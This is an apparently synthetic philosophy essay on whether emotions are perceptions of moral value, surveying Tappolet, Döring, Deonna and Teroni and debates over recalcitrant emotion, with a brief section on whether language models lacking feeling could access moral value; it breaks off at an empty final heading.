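# Emotions as perceptions of moral value, and whether an AI could have such access

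## What does it mean to perceive value through emotion?

The perceptual theory of emotion, or perceptualism, is the view that emotions are, or essentially involve, perception-like experiences of value. Someone who fears a dog experiences it as dangerous, roughly as someone who looks at a poppy experiences it as red. Hutcheson held a similar view in the eighteenth century, and Tappolet (2016) and Döring (2007) have defended perceptualism at length. It interests philosophers largely because it bears on moral epistemology, the study of how anyone could know or reasonably believe that something is right or wrong. If emotions resemble perceptions, they might support moral beliefs as sight supports beliefs about colour.

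Suppose Ruth is in a team meeting when a colleague, Colin, reads a junior's draft aloud in a mocking voice and continues after the junior has gone red and stopped answering. Ruth feels indignation, and on that basis she comes to believe that what Colin did was wrong.

Ruth's indignation is about Colin's treatment of the junior, which is its object. It also has a formal object, which is the evaluative property (a way of being good or bad, such as being dangerous, unjust or admirable) that a person implicitly ascribes to a thing by having that type of emotion about it. The formal object of fear, for example, is danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) notes some controversy over which property belongs to which emotion, but injustice is a reasonable choice for indignation, and in a case like Colin's little further argument is needed to get from "unjust" to "wrong".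 An emotion is fitting when its object really has the property ascribed to it. If Colin's conduct was unjust, then Ruth's indignation is fitting, even if she would lose a promotion by showing it.

Ruth could not have been indignant at Colin without another mental state that gave the emotion its object. This supporting state is the emotion's cognitive base. Here it was perception, since she saw and heard him. If she had read about the meeting in an email that evening, it would have been a belief. When the base is a belief and the person gives it up, the emotion usually ends too. Tappolet gives the example of someone who fears that a friend was harmed in an accident and stops being afraid on hearing that he is safe.

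Cowan's *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness* lists five elements that most philosophers of emotion find in standard cases: a representation of the object, an evaluation of it, a motivation that makes sense given both, a characteristic feeling, and changes in the body. Ruth's episode has all five. She sees Colin, takes his conduct to be unjust, wants to interrupt, and feels the sting of it, and her face grows hot. Theories of emotion differ largely over which of these elements make up the emotion and which are only its causes or effects.

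### Feelings and judgements

The older of the two views that perceptualists want to replace is that an emotion is a feeling. William James published the best-known version in 1884, in which the feeling is an awareness of changes in one's own body. When Ruth perceives what Colin is doing, her face heats and her jaw tightens, and her awareness of those changes is her indignation. James accepted that this reverses the common-sense order of events, so that people are afraid because they tremble. His theory explains well why emotions feel like anything at all, but it has more trouble distinguishing one emotion from another. Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the visceral changes in fear and anger are indistinguishable, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later research has not fully settled the matter.

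Tappolet does not think that difficulty is decisive and relies on two others. The first is that Ruth's indignation is about Colin, while a headache is not about anything. The second is that someone who knew more about the meeting could tell Ruth that her indignation is misplaced, but nobody could sensibly tell her that her headache is a mistake. A defender of James might reply that headaches represent the state of the body and can get it wrong. Tappolet answers that what makes an emotion appropriate typically lies outside the body. Ruth can also give reasons for her indignation (the mocking voice, the junior's silence), and it is hard to see how anyone could give reasons of that kind for a bare sensation.

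On the other view, emotions are a kind of value judgement. In the simplest version, to be indignant at something is to judge it unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum among the view's proponents, and traces the idea to the Stoics. The view easily explains aboutness and fit, since a judgement is about something and is true or false. The simple version leaves out the difference between judging and feeling. In an example of Döring's, two friends at a zoo evaluate a gorilla as equally dangerous, but one is afraid and the other, who trusts the bars, is calm. Their shared evaluation cannot explain why only one of them is afraid. When the calm friend notices that someone has left the cage door open, her evaluation becomes a fearful one, though she would still put it in the same words.

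Tappolet raises two further objections to the judgement theory. First, a sparrow can fear a cat, and small children can be angry or sad, without the concepts that an evaluative judgement requires. Second, people go on fearing a tiny spider while judging that it is harmless. A judgement theorist has to say that a person with such an emotion, which philosophers call recalcitrant, holds two contradictory judgements, and this seems to overstate what is wrong with her.

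Judgement theorists have broadened the notion of judgement to meet these points. Solomon held that the relevant judgements contain a desire, and Nussbaum allowed them to be wordless and turbulent, so that animals could make them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the notion of judgement is broad enough, the theory becomes trivially true and no longer explains what emotions are. Other philosophers keep the original notion of judgement and add a feeling or a desire as a separate ingredient. Döring objects that this produces a list without explaining why its items belong together. A third approach weakens the judgement to a thought that one entertains without endorsing it. This fits the spider case but makes it hard to see why fear moves anyone to act. Tappolet remarks that a person who construes a cloud as a horse feels no temptation to ride it.

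The perceptual theory is meant to keep the feeling from the first view and the aboutness from the second. Tappolet holds that emotions are essentially perceptual experiences of evaluative properties. She writes "experiences" because perceiving implies success. Nobody can perceive that a cat is grey unless it is grey, but a grey cat can look black. Similarly, if Colin's act was unjust and nothing has gone wrong in Ruth's response, she perceives its injustice. If he and the junior were rehearsing a comic sketch, she has experienced an injustice that wasn't there. Tappolet also holds that the evaluative part of the experience is non-conceptual. Ruth needs concepts to understand that this is a meeting and that is a draft, but she doesn't need the concept of injustice for Colin's conduct to strike her as unjust, just as an infant doesn't need the concept of jaggedness to see a jagged ridge. The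 theory can therefore also cover the sparrow.

Döring speaks of "affective perception". She takes from Peter Goldie the idea of a feeling towards something, which she distinguishes from the bodily feelings James had in mind. The heat in Ruth's face is a bodily feeling, while her indignation is a feeling towards what Colin did, and the evaluation is part of how it feels. Jesse Prinz stays closer to James, holding that emotions literally are perceptions of bodily changes, and that these perceptions represent dangers or losses because their function is to indicate them. The case for any of these versions rests mainly on features that emotions share with sensory experience. For example, both arise automatically and can be mistaken.

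### Three separate claims

So far the theory is a claim about the mind. Writers often combine it with a claim about knowledge, called epistemic perceptualism, which holds that emotions justify evaluative beliefs in the way that perceptual experiences justify empirical ones. They sometimes combine it with a claim about value itself, that what is shameful or unjust depends on how people respond emotionally. A person can accept the claim about the mind and reject the other two.

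Cowan, who now prefers the name "epistemic sentimentalism" for epistemic perceptualism, says that the perceptual theory does not entail it, although anyone who accepts the theory has some reason to look into it. Someone could grant that Ruth has an experience of injustice but distrust it, on the grounds that such experiences come mostly from rivalry and bad moods. A sceptic who believed that nothing has any value could even hold that emotions are perceptual experiences that are always inaccurate. Döring uses "perception" differently. For her, emotions are perceptions in the sense that they play the same role as perception in justifying other states. This makes the two claims nearly equivalent, but it is largely a choice about what "perception" means, and it does not settle whether Ruth's indignation supports her belief.

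Emotions could be a source of evaluative knowledge without being fully like sense experience. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* distinguishes an epistemic analogy from a psychological one. The epistemic analogy is that evaluative knowledge depends on emotion as empirical knowledge depends on perception. The psychological analogy concerns what the two kinds of state are like. The paper's view requires only the epistemic analogy, and the psychological one explains why emotions have this role in knowledge. In an example the paper quotes from Döring, an onlooker feels indignation at a caretaker's harsh treatment of a toddler. It seems to the onlooker that the punishment is in fact unjust, just as it seems to someone who sees a cat on a mat that the cat is there.

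Cowan holds that emotion is a source of immediate justification for evaluative beliefs, but leaves open whether there are others. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* goes further and holds that all substantive evaluative knowledge ultimately rests on emotion. The only exceptions are conceptual truths, such as that two situations cannot differ in value without differing in some other way. The difference matters for someone who lacks emotion. She may be able to use another source if there is one, but if emotion is the only source, she can know what is wrong only through people who have it.

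The claim about value itself usually takes the form of a biconditional. *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* (Kurth, Crosby and Basse, 2018) states it for shame: a thing is shameful if and only if it is appropriate to feel shame towards it. Neo-sentimentalist philosophers commonly read this as an account of both the concept of the shameful and the property, so that facts about what is shameful are ultimately facts about shame. Tappolet accepts the biconditional but takes "appropriate" to mean accurate. As Kurth and colleagues explain, she thinks that evaluative concepts depend on emotional responses but that evaluative properties are fully objective. On this view, nobody could think of things as shameful without having felt shame, but things could be shameful even if nobody could feel it. If the same holds for injustice, Colin's act would have been just as unjust in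 an office where nobody was capable of indignation. Tappolet thus holds the perceptual theory without making value depend on emotion, just as someone can hold that people see colours without deciding whether colours depend on being seen.

### The regress problem

Part of the appeal of epistemic perceptualism is that it would answer an old sceptical argument. Ask Ruth why Colin's act was wrong, and she may say that it is wrong to humiliate people for sport. Ask why she believes that, and she will probably reach for another moral belief, which invites the same question. Her first belief has inferential justification, meaning that it rests on other beliefs. A belief has immediate justification when its support does not rest on the justification of any other belief. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* turns the difficulty into a series of steps, which come to this:

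1. If a moral belief has justification, it has it either immediately or by inference.
2. Immediate justification could come only from the believer's experience or from a self-justifying content.
3. Experience justifies no moral belief.
4. No moral belief has a self-justifying content.
5. If a moral belief has justification by inference, its supports either include other moral beliefs or do not.
6. Non-moral beliefs on their own never justify a moral belief.
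7. Moral beliefs cannot all rest on further moral beliefs, since the chain would end in a belief without justification, run in a circle or go on for ever.

It follows that no moral belief has any justification. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject a step, and the epistemic perceptualist rejects step 3. Ruth saw what Colin did and it struck her as unjust. If that experience justifies her belief immediately, she does not need a further belief to support it, so the questioning can stop there.

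Other philosophers stop the regress elsewhere. Some deny step 4 and hold that certain moral principles are self-evident. Coherentists deny step 7, since they see nothing wrong with beliefs that support one another in a circle. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* argues against step 6. Believing that an old man has collapsed and is in pain seems to justify believing, without a moral premise, that something bad has happened and that one ought to help. The usual reply, that no "ought" follows from an "is", concerns only entailment, and most everyday beliefs have good support that does not entail them. If that is right, Ruth could infer that the act was wrong directly from the junior's red face, and her indignation might add nothing to her justification.

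The regress argument therefore shows that something is needed to end the regress, but not that emotion ends it. Cowan adds that the argument will interest only those who think justification runs in a line, from belief to supporting belief. He finds the emotional answer attractive because people plainly have emotions, whereas an appeal to rational intuition requires positing a further faculty.

The justification is modest. Cowan calls it prima facie, meaning that it is enough to make a belief permissible in the absence of defeaters, which are pieces of information that remove or weaken the support. Some defeaters count against the belief itself, as when Ruth learns about the comic sketch. Others count against the reliability of the emotion. Kurth and colleagues give the example of a medication known to cloud people's evaluations, which would lead others to discount the shame that someone felt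 while taking it. They report that Tappolet relies on shared habits of discounting like this to distinguish appropriate emotions from the rest. Ruth does not have to rule out every possible defeater before she believes anything, but she does have to revise her belief when she encounters one.

Having a justification for a belief is also different from using it. If Ruth feels the indignation but believes that Colin acted wrongly only because she has always disliked him, she has a good basis for her belief but doesn't base her belief on it. Philosophers disagree about what would give an emotion the power to justify a belief. Cowan mentions two candidates, the reliability of the process that produces the emotion and the way the emotion presents its content as true.

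### Machines that make moral judgements

If people get their basic evidence about value by feeling, a system that feels nothing must either learn about value in some other way or depend on people who do feel. Whether the feeling itself is needed is disputed. Döring, following Goldie, holds that what an emotion is about is part of what it is like to have it. She contrasts this with the hope of describing emotions entirely by their causal role.

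Language models make the question pressing. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. In pre-training, its developers adjust the numbers until the network predicts well across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, they adjust the numbers further so that the model follows instructions and behaves as they intend, using sample answers, ratings from people or other models, and tasks whose results a program can check. When given a description of Ruth's meeting, such a model will usually reply that Colin acted wrongly.

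## How much is emotion like perception?

Tappolet argues for the perceptual theory mainly by analogy. She lists the features that emotions share with ordinary sensory experiences, such as seeing a field of blue poppies, and concludes that emotions are perceptual experiences too. Such an argument can make its conclusion plausible but cannot prove it, because two things can share many features and still differ in kind. It is more persuasive if the shared features are the ones that make perception a source of knowledge.

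### The argument from analogy

Seeing blue feels like something, and so does disgust. Tappolet doubts that anyone has an emotion without feeling it. She thinks that in most supposed cases of unfelt emotion, the person has the feeling but has not attended to or recognised it, as when someone does not realise he is angry with his partner until a friend points it out.

Emotions and sensory experiences are also passive. Ruth did not decide to be indignant at Colin, and she could not have chosen to be charmed by him, just as she could not choose to see white snow as orange. She might calm herself indirectly, by breathing slowly or going for a walk. Something in the world normally triggers each kind of state. The colour of the poppy causes the experience of blue, and Colin's mocking voice causes the indignation. Both can also be accurate or inaccurate, which is why people criticise a fear of harmless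 spiders.

None of these features belongs only to perception. Headaches have a felt character and arrive uninvited, while beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate and few people can form them at will. A defender of the analogy needs a feature that emotions and perceptions share but judgements lack, and Tappolet's main candidate is non-conceptual content. She defines concepts by their role in reasoning. Someone who judges that this cat is black and that this crow is black can infer that at least two animals are black, and we can explain the inference only by supposing that the concept "black" is a component of all three judgements. A visual experience of the cat is more like a picture, and we don't need to suppose that it has such components. Tappolet thinks the evaluative part of an emotion is similar. A gardener who fears that heavy rain will ruin her poppies will probably feel relief if they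 survive, but she does not infer the relief from the fear, and Tappolet does not think she is irrational if she feels none.

Mikko Salmela has objected that emotions do constrain one another in this way. Someone who was afraid, for example, ought to feel relief once the threat has gone. Yip replies in *Emotion as High-Level Perception* that perceptions are linked in a similar way. In the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, anyone who sees the long protrusion as ears has to see the small notch opposite as a rabbit's mouth. Yip does not think either case involves a real demand of reason.

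Tappolet also compares the intensity of emotions to the experience of colour. People can see many more shades of blue than they have words or concepts for, because the experience varies continuously with the colour. Emotions vary continuously too. She cites the philosopher C. D. Broad's remark that intense fear may suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. If Ruth's indignation grew as Colin went on, it may have represented his conduct as increasingly unjust. Lastly, emotions, like optical illusions, can persist against a person's better judgement.

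### Emotion and action

*Seeing What to Do* (Döring 2007) gives a different argument for affective perception, based on how emotions explain action. Suppose Ruth interrupts Colin because he is being cruel. On the usual account, a belief and a desire together produce her action. The belief that Colin is being cruel can be correct, but she could hold it and do nothing. A desire to stop him would move her to act, but the world has to change to fit a desire. Unlike a belief, a desire isn't mistaken when it doesn't match the facts. Döring worries that adding a desire to the belief explains why Ruth acted, but not why acting was a reasonable response to what she saw. Indignation explains both. It presents Colin's conduct as unjust, so it can be right or wrong about him, and it moves Ruth by presenting his conduct that way. She can therefore act from emotion and still act for a reason.

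A follower of Hume would reply that a true belief and a suitable desire are enough to make an action reasonable, so the perceptualist has to say what the felt evaluation adds. Poellner (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Perceptual Model of Emotion*, finds an answer in Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century. For Scheler, having positive value partly consists in meriting existence or continued existence, and a thing with negative value merits the opposite. People experience this merit by feeling drawn to the thing or repelled by it. The attraction or repulsion seems to come from the thing itself, unlike hunger, which people experience as a fact about themselves. If Scheler is right, nobody could be fully aware of Colin's cruelty *as* cruelty and feel nothing against it, and we need no separate desire to explain Ruth's inclination to stop him.

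Tappolet does not think every emotion is linked to motivation. A person can admire an alpine landscape without being inclined to do anything, and she argues that even fear need not come with a motivation. Döring's argument therefore works better for indignation than for emotions in general.

### How literally to take the comparison

Tappolet takes the comparison with perception literally, though she does not count emotions as sensory experiences. Döring's argument requires only that emotions and perceptions share a role in justification. Scheler and Jean-Paul Sartre, as Poellner reads them, apply the perceptual model to some emotions and not to others. They also allow for cases where the object is absent. A soldier who fears tomorrow's battle does not perceive its danger, but he imagines what it would be like to face it, and his fear depends on what he would experience if he did.

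In *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, Milona distinguishes two views about how much of an emotion is perceptual. A hiker who fears a bear evaluates it as dangerous, has the bodily sensations of fear, wants to get away and keeps her eyes on the animal. According to identity perceptualism, her fear is nothing more than an affective representation of the bear as dangerous. According to parthood perceptualism, that representation is an essential part of her fear, but something else is essential too, perhaps a tendency to avoid the bear. Almost all perceptualists hold the identity view, and Milona knows of nobody who explicitly defends the parthood view. But he points out that the parthood view would be enough for perceptualism's accounts of evaluative knowledge and of how emotions make actions reasonable. So even if an opponent shows that Ruth's indignation includes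 an urge to interrupt, it could still give her evidence.

Yip compares emotion to high-level perception, which is more sophisticated than the sort of perception Tappolet compares it to. Someone who looks at a basketball sees something orange and round. Philosophers disagree about whether she also *sees* that it is a basketball or only comes to believe it, and those who think she sees it accept high-level perception. Yip follows Robert Roberts, for whom an emotion is a construal of a situation in terms of something the person cares about. A construal is the way something looks to a person, as the duck-rabbit drawing can look like a duck, rather than something she adds afterwards.

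Construals draw on concepts, so Yip has to account for infants, whom Tappolet used against the judgement theory. He suggests that they begin with only a general positive or negative affect, and acquire anger or shame when they acquire the concepts needed to construe situations in the right way. In support of this proposal, which he calls speculative, he cites findings that babies' facial expressions in the first months are a poor match for the emotions their situations should provoke, and that embarrassment depends on self-recognition.

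Yip counts emotions as perceptions if, like perception, they give people access to properties in the world, let them respond to those properties, and justify beliefs about them. This is a sensible way to keep the debate from becoming a tally of similarities and differences. But like Döring's use of the word "perception", this definition already includes the epistemic claim, so it can't be used to argue for that claim.

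### Objections to the analogy

One objection to treating emotions as perceptions is that people have no organ for detecting injustice as they have eyes for seeing. Tappolet replies that perception doesn't always need an organ of its own. Proprioception, the sense of one's own posture and movement, relies on receptors in the joints that hardly count as organs, and people perceive speech partly by ear and partly by watching the speaker's face. In her view, the lack of an organ shows only that emotions are not *sensory* experiences.

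Whiting (2012), in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, gives a version of the objection that this reply does not answer. He argues that every perception presents its content in a particular manner, as sight presents an apple visually. Emotions don't present their content in the manner of any of the five senses, since people who are both blind and deaf feel fear, and people without smell or taste feel disgust. That leaves only feeling. But the feeling in fear, as Whiting describes it, is an unpleasant edginess in the guts and limbs, which doesn't present anything as dangerous. He considers someone who feels smug on realising that he built a certain house. The smugness as a whole is about the house and its builder, but it combines the realisation, which supplies that content, with a feeling that on its own is just pleasant.

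Perceptualists reply that Whiting has described the feeling wrongly. Tappolet notes that the best way to convey how disgusted one was by a rotting carcass is to describe the carcass and the worms. In an example of Poellner's, a colleague's reply itself strikes one as mean-spirited. Whiting can answer that such descriptions fit the compound and not the feeling within it. Both sides rely on introspection, which may not be able to settle the matter. Yip admits, about a closely related dispute, that he finds it hard to tell by introspection whether being moved presents an object as dangerous or responds to its already seeming dangerous.

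Emotions are also positive or negative, while seeing blue is neither. Yip answers that an emotion construes a situation as helping or threatening something the person cares about, so it is bound to feel good or bad. He adds that some perceptions also seem to call for a response. Susanna Siegel describes talking to someone whose long fringe has fallen over one eye, and experiencing the hair as calling for someone to move it aside. Mixed emotions may seem to be another difference, since the same thing can both attract and frighten a person. Tappolet replies that a climbing route over a high cliff can really be both attractive and frightening, so both emotions may be accurate.

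Emotions depend on what a person cares about, and this difference from perception is harder to explain away. Someone may fear rain if she has planned a hike but not if her garden is parched, and a person in a serene mood feels less indignation at an offensive remark. Tappolet answers that moods and expectations also affect sight, by directing attention, though she accepts that emotions are more open to such influences. Yip compares the dependence on concerns to the way people always see a house from a particular position. His comparison suits danger well, since the same storm can be bad for the hiker and good for the gardener, but it suits injustice less well. Whether Colin wronged the junior does not depend on what Ruth cares about, so if she feels indignation only on behalf of people she likes, she is missing some injustices because of her concerns.

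Finally, emotions need a cognitive base, unlike sensory perceptions. Ruth needs no prior experience to hear Colin. Yip replies that much of perception is also the product of further processing. To see how far away something is, the brain combines input from both eyes with cues from texture and from the body's position, yet we still say that people see depth. The cognitive base of an emotion can also be unconscious. A veteran soldier in unfamiliar country, for example, may suddenly feel afraid without being able to say what he noticed. These cases support the comparison with perception when fear arises on the spot. They are less helpful when someone reads a headline about a recession and begins to fear for her job, because her fear seems to start from things she already believes. Yip suggests that the headline and the threat might both emerge from unconscious processing here too, but he offers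 this only as a possibility.

People can also fear monsters they have only imagined, whereas they can see only things that help cause the experience. Tappolet concedes that emotions give less direct access to the world than the senses do. She replies with a liberal account of perception as a kind of awareness of things and their qualities, and finds nothing in the concept that rules out awareness of imagined or remembered things. She adds that readers who dislike this may call emotions "quasi-perceptions", since she thinks the choice of word is unimportant. The liberal account protects the theory, but it weakens the analogy as an argument about knowledge. People trust their eyes partly because what they see depends on what is in front of them, and the liberal account doesn't require perception to depend on its object in this way.

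### Emotions as attitudes and reactions

Some philosophers, of whom Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni are the best known, think that emotions are evaluations but deny that emotions represent their objects as having value. In an example from *The reactive theory of emotions* (Massin 2021), a person can desire that a tiger go away, hope that it does, or rejoice that it does. The content stays the same and only the attitude changes. Deonna and Teroni think that fear, anger and joy are different attitudes in the same way, whereas the perceptual theory treats them as one attitude with different contents.

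Deonna and Teroni explain how emotions evaluate things by comparing them with beliefs. A belief that it is raining is correct only if it is true that it is raining, but the believer need not be thinking about truth, because taking something as true is part of the attitude of believing. Likewise, someone who fears a dog takes it as dangerous. On their view, her fear is an experience of her body as ready to flee, freeze or strike first, and this attitude is correct if and only if the dog is dangerous. Anger is an experience of the body as ready to retaliate. One advantage of the view is that it doesn't require direct acquaintance with a property of danger, an idea Deonna and Teroni find mysterious.

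Milona replies that perceptualists can distinguish fear from anger the way people distinguish seeing from hearing. Visual and auditory experiences plausibly differ in what they present, yet both are perceptual. A parthood perceptualist can also say that fear and anger differ in their action tendencies. The dispute matters less for the question of knowledge than it may seem, because Deonna and Teroni agree that people become aware of value through emotions when all goes well. If they are right, Ruth could still discover an injustice through her indignation.

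Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, denies this. He accepts that emotions are evaluative attitudes but thinks that they acknowledge values of which the person is already aware. Part of his evidence is that it sounds incoherent to say that Sam is angry about Sally's remark, but not because it seemed to him even remotely offensive. Müller concludes that the remark has to strike Sam as offensive first, and that his anger is a response to it in that light. A perceptualist can grant that the sentence is odd and explain it differently. If being angry at the remark just *is* experiencing it as offensive, nobody could be angry at it without its seeming offensive, and neither would have to come first. Müller rejects this explanation because it leaves out that people feel emotions for reasons.

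Massin's reactive theory has the same structure and gives more detail about what precedes the emotion. On his view, to fear a tiger is to have an attitude of fear towards it in reaction to its appearing dangerous. That appearance may be a perception, a memory, an expectation, an act of imagination or an ordinary belief. It can occur without any emotion, as when someone on a gloomy day hears the beauty of a piece of music but is not moved. Massin quotes the phenomenologist Adolf Reinach, who wrote that two men may feel the meanness of an action equally clearly and react to it quite differently. Although anyone can remain unmoved, the possible reactions are limited, since no one can fear a thing because it seems admirable.

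If Müller and Massin are right, Ruth found out that Colin was unjust before she felt indignant, and a colleague who felt no indignation could have noticed the injustice just as well. The unmoved listener matters here because he seems to recognise beauty without feeling anything. On Poellner's reading of Scheler, full awareness of beauty involves felt approval, so the listener could not have it. (Massin counts Scheler as an early reactive theorist, but Poellner rejects that reading and blames it on Scheler's inconsistent terminology.) A perceptualist might say that the listener merely recognises the sort of music that has moved him before. That is credible for a familiar style, but less so for a new piece whose beauty he grasps at once. The reactive theory, however, often places a perception of value before the emotion without explaining how that perception works. Massin accepts that the theory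 often relies on such perceptions, and that it is as open as the perceptual theory to the complaint that they are mysterious.

### The Receptive Theory

Tappolet has since revised part of her view. Her Receptive Theory, proposed in 2023, gives up the claim that emotions are perceptions in any strict sense. She says she was once convinced by her strategy of playing down the differences between emotion and perception and widening the notion of perception, but now sees a better way. A broad notion of perception might commit people to saying they can literally see numbers or ghosts. On a strict notion, the thing perceived must cause the perception, and the perception must belong to a sense. Emotions meet neither condition, because they depend on cognitive bases and have no sense organ.

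She still holds that emotions represent value non-conceptually, but she compares them to analog magnitude representations rather than to sight. These are the rough estimates of number, duration or distance that people and animals make without counting or measuring. An analog representation varies with what it represents, as the hand of a watch moves with time. Such estimates are not tied to any one sense, so a state can be non-conceptual without being a perception.

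The philosopher Jacob Beck argues that pigeons' representations of number are non-conceptual. Pigeons can tell two numbers apart only if the smaller is no more than about nine-tenths of the larger, so they can represent 38 pecks as fewer than 47, and 40 as fewer than 50, but not 38 as fewer than 40. If a pigeon had concepts of these numbers, it could recombine them freely, just as anyone who can think that the crow is black and the cat is ginger can also think that the crow is ginger. Since the pigeon can't represent 38 as fewer than 40, Beck concludes that its representations are not made of concepts.

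Tappolet suggests that emotions may work similarly. She imagines cheeses placed on a scale of disgustingness. A diner's disgust might distinguish a cheese at 38 from one at 47, and one at 40 from one at 50, but not one at 38 from one at 40. She says that this is speculation. No experiment has found such a ratio for disgust, and there is no objective scale of disgustingness on which to look for one, although she thinks researchers could in principle measure a scale for each individual.

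Despite her change of mind, Tappolet still holds that an emotion can give prima facie justification to an evaluative belief based on it. One objection is that only states at the sensory edge of the mind can justify beliefs immediately. She replies that people often base beliefs about number on a rough sense of quantity, and that these beliefs seem prima facie justified even though the sense of quantity is not strictly a perception. Her reply makes it harder to dismiss emotions merely because they are not perceptions, but it does less to show that they are trustworthy. An experimenter can check a pigeon's estimate by counting the pecks, but nobody has a comparable way to check how unjust Colin was.

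## What does an emotion that defies one's judgement show?

Suppose that Ruth is afraid of flying, although she knows that the drive to the airport is more dangerous than the flight. Her fear is recalcitrant, meaning that it persists even though she judges that flying is not dangerous. Philosophers often compare such fears with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in small fins. The fins fold back along one line and point away from the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both.

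Because recalcitrance counts against the judgement theory as well as for Tappolet's comparison with perception, it matters more than most of the other resemblances.

### The argument from recalcitrance

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Ruth is afraid of flying and sincerely judges that flying is not dangerous.
2. If being afraid of something included judging it to be dangerous, Ruth would judge both that flying is dangerous and that it is not.
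3. Ruth does not hold these contradictory judgements.
4. So being afraid of something does not include judging it to be dangerous.
5. Her fear nevertheless conflicts with her judgement, because it presents flying as dangerous.
6. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a perceptual experience conflicts with a judgement in the same way.
7. So emotions probably represent things in something like the way perceptual experiences do.

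The first four steps tell against the judgement theory, and the other three favour the perceptual one.

A judgement theorist will probably deny step 3. People sometimes contradict themselves, and Ruth's white knuckles look like evidence that part of her thinks the plane will crash. D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*, answer by looking at how such people otherwise behave. People who are afraid of flying don't worry when their friends fly, and don't buy insurance when they fly themselves. They tend to say they can't help being afraid, and make no serious attempt to defend the fear. A judgement theorist could insist that Ruth must believe in the danger simply because she is afraid, but that would again make the theory trivial.

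Another reply is that Ruth is really afraid of having a panic attack on the plane, which she rightly thinks is likely. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that this may be true of some phobias. This reply is harder to extend to other emotions. Tappolet mentions the only survivor of an avalanche, who feels guilty while believing that he has no reason to, and someone who is ashamed of his big ears while judging that there is nothing shameful about them. It isn't clear what else these people could feel guilty about or ashamed of.

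Döring calls the relation between Ruth's fear and her judgement "conflict without contradiction". On Laasik's (2020) account in *Recalcitrant Emotions*, the conflict is more than a psychological strain, because the fear and the judgement represent the world in different ways. Yet they don't contradict each other, since Ruth can keep both without being irrational. If she had two contradictory judgements, she would have to give one up.

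Döring has two explanations of how this is possible. The first, which Tappolet shares, is that emotions and perceptions have non-conceptual content and so do not stand in inferential relations. The second is that judging something means regarding it as true, whereas people regard the content of a perception or an emotion as true only by default, because they treat both as systems that supply information about their surroundings and are sometimes wrong. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines stops trusting her eyes about those lines but still trusts them about everything else. Ruth can likewise stop trusting her fear of flying while still trusting her emotions about other things.

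Laasik doubts that people think of their emotions as a reliable but fallible system, the way they may think of their eyes. Their attitudes to their own emotions are more complicated. Someone might, for example, trust his fears but have learned to ignore his jealousy. Using Döring's explanation in moral epistemology raises a further difficulty. Even if people do treat emotions as true by default, it doesn't follow that they are right to, and epistemic perceptualism has to show that they are.

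### An alternative from D'Arms and Jacobson

D'Arms and Jacobson use recalcitrant emotions against both the judgement theory and a weaker version of it, which they call "quasijudgmentalism", but they do not conclude that emotions are perceptions. On the weaker theory, a frightened person need only entertain the thought of danger or construe the situation as dangerous. D'Arms and Jacobson think this theory has not explained what a construal is. If anyone who fears a thing automatically counts as construing it as dangerous, the claim that fear involves a construal is trivial. If a construal requires something more, the theory's defenders have to say what is in Ruth's mind besides her fear.

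Patricia Greenspan, whose work prompted the weaker theory, offers a possible answer in an essay in the same volume. She holds that the feeling itself conveys the emotion's evaluative content, which is not a separate mental event, so we should not expect to find anything besides the fear. Tappolet could say much the same. But D'Arms and Jacobson's challenge applies to Tappolet as well, because "Ruth perceives flying as dangerous" might also just mean that Ruth is afraid. To give that description more content, Tappolet needs the other similarities between emotion and perception, since recalcitrance alone can't support the perceptual theory.

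D'Arms and Jacobson themselves propose that the thought of danger is a standard for fear and not a part of it. They call such standards norms of fittingness. The fact that a growling dog is only a pug bears on whether it is fearsome, and is more likely to calm a frightened parent than the thought that she ought to set her children an example. On this account, Ruth's fear is recalcitrant because it does not meet a standard she accepts.

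The proposal matters to them because they want to defend sentimentalism, the view that evaluative concepts depend on emotions. Philippa Foot had objected that the emotions depend on the concepts instead. If guilt already includes the thought that one has done wrong, nobody can use guilt to explain what wrongness is. Recalcitrant guilt suggests that guilt does not include this thought, since people can feel guilty while believing that they are not at fault.

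D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguish risk, which an actuary can measure, from fearsomeness, which is an evaluation. We can know how often a hobby becomes a habit and still ask whether the habit is something to fear. In the flying example, Ruth knows from the accident figures that the risk is small, but she might think that even a small risk of a plane crash merits fear. Her fear would then not conflict with her judgements. For the argument from recalcitrance to work, she has to judge both that flying is statistically safe and that it is not fearsome.

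### The irrationality objection

According to step 6, recalcitrant emotions and illusions conflict with judgement in the same way. Bennett Helm and Michael Brady deny this. As Tappolet reports his argument, Helm agrees that a recalcitrant emotion is not as incoherent as a contradiction, but he thinks it involves some irrationality. A straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and there is nothing irrational in that. Brady adds that someone with a recalcitrant emotion is rationally required to change either the emotion or the judgement. It would make no sense to tell someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines that she must either stop seeing them as unequal or change her mind about their length.

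Grzankowski argues in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions* that the judgement theory predicts too much conflict and the perceptual theory predicts none. He adds that the problem also arises with emotions that don't persist. A walker comes round a corner, sees a large, brightly coloured snake and is afraid. She then recognises it as a harmless species that mimics a venomous one, and calms down. Her fear wasn't recalcitrant, but it seems she *should* have calmed down, and defenders of the perceptual theory have to explain why.

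### Replies to the objection

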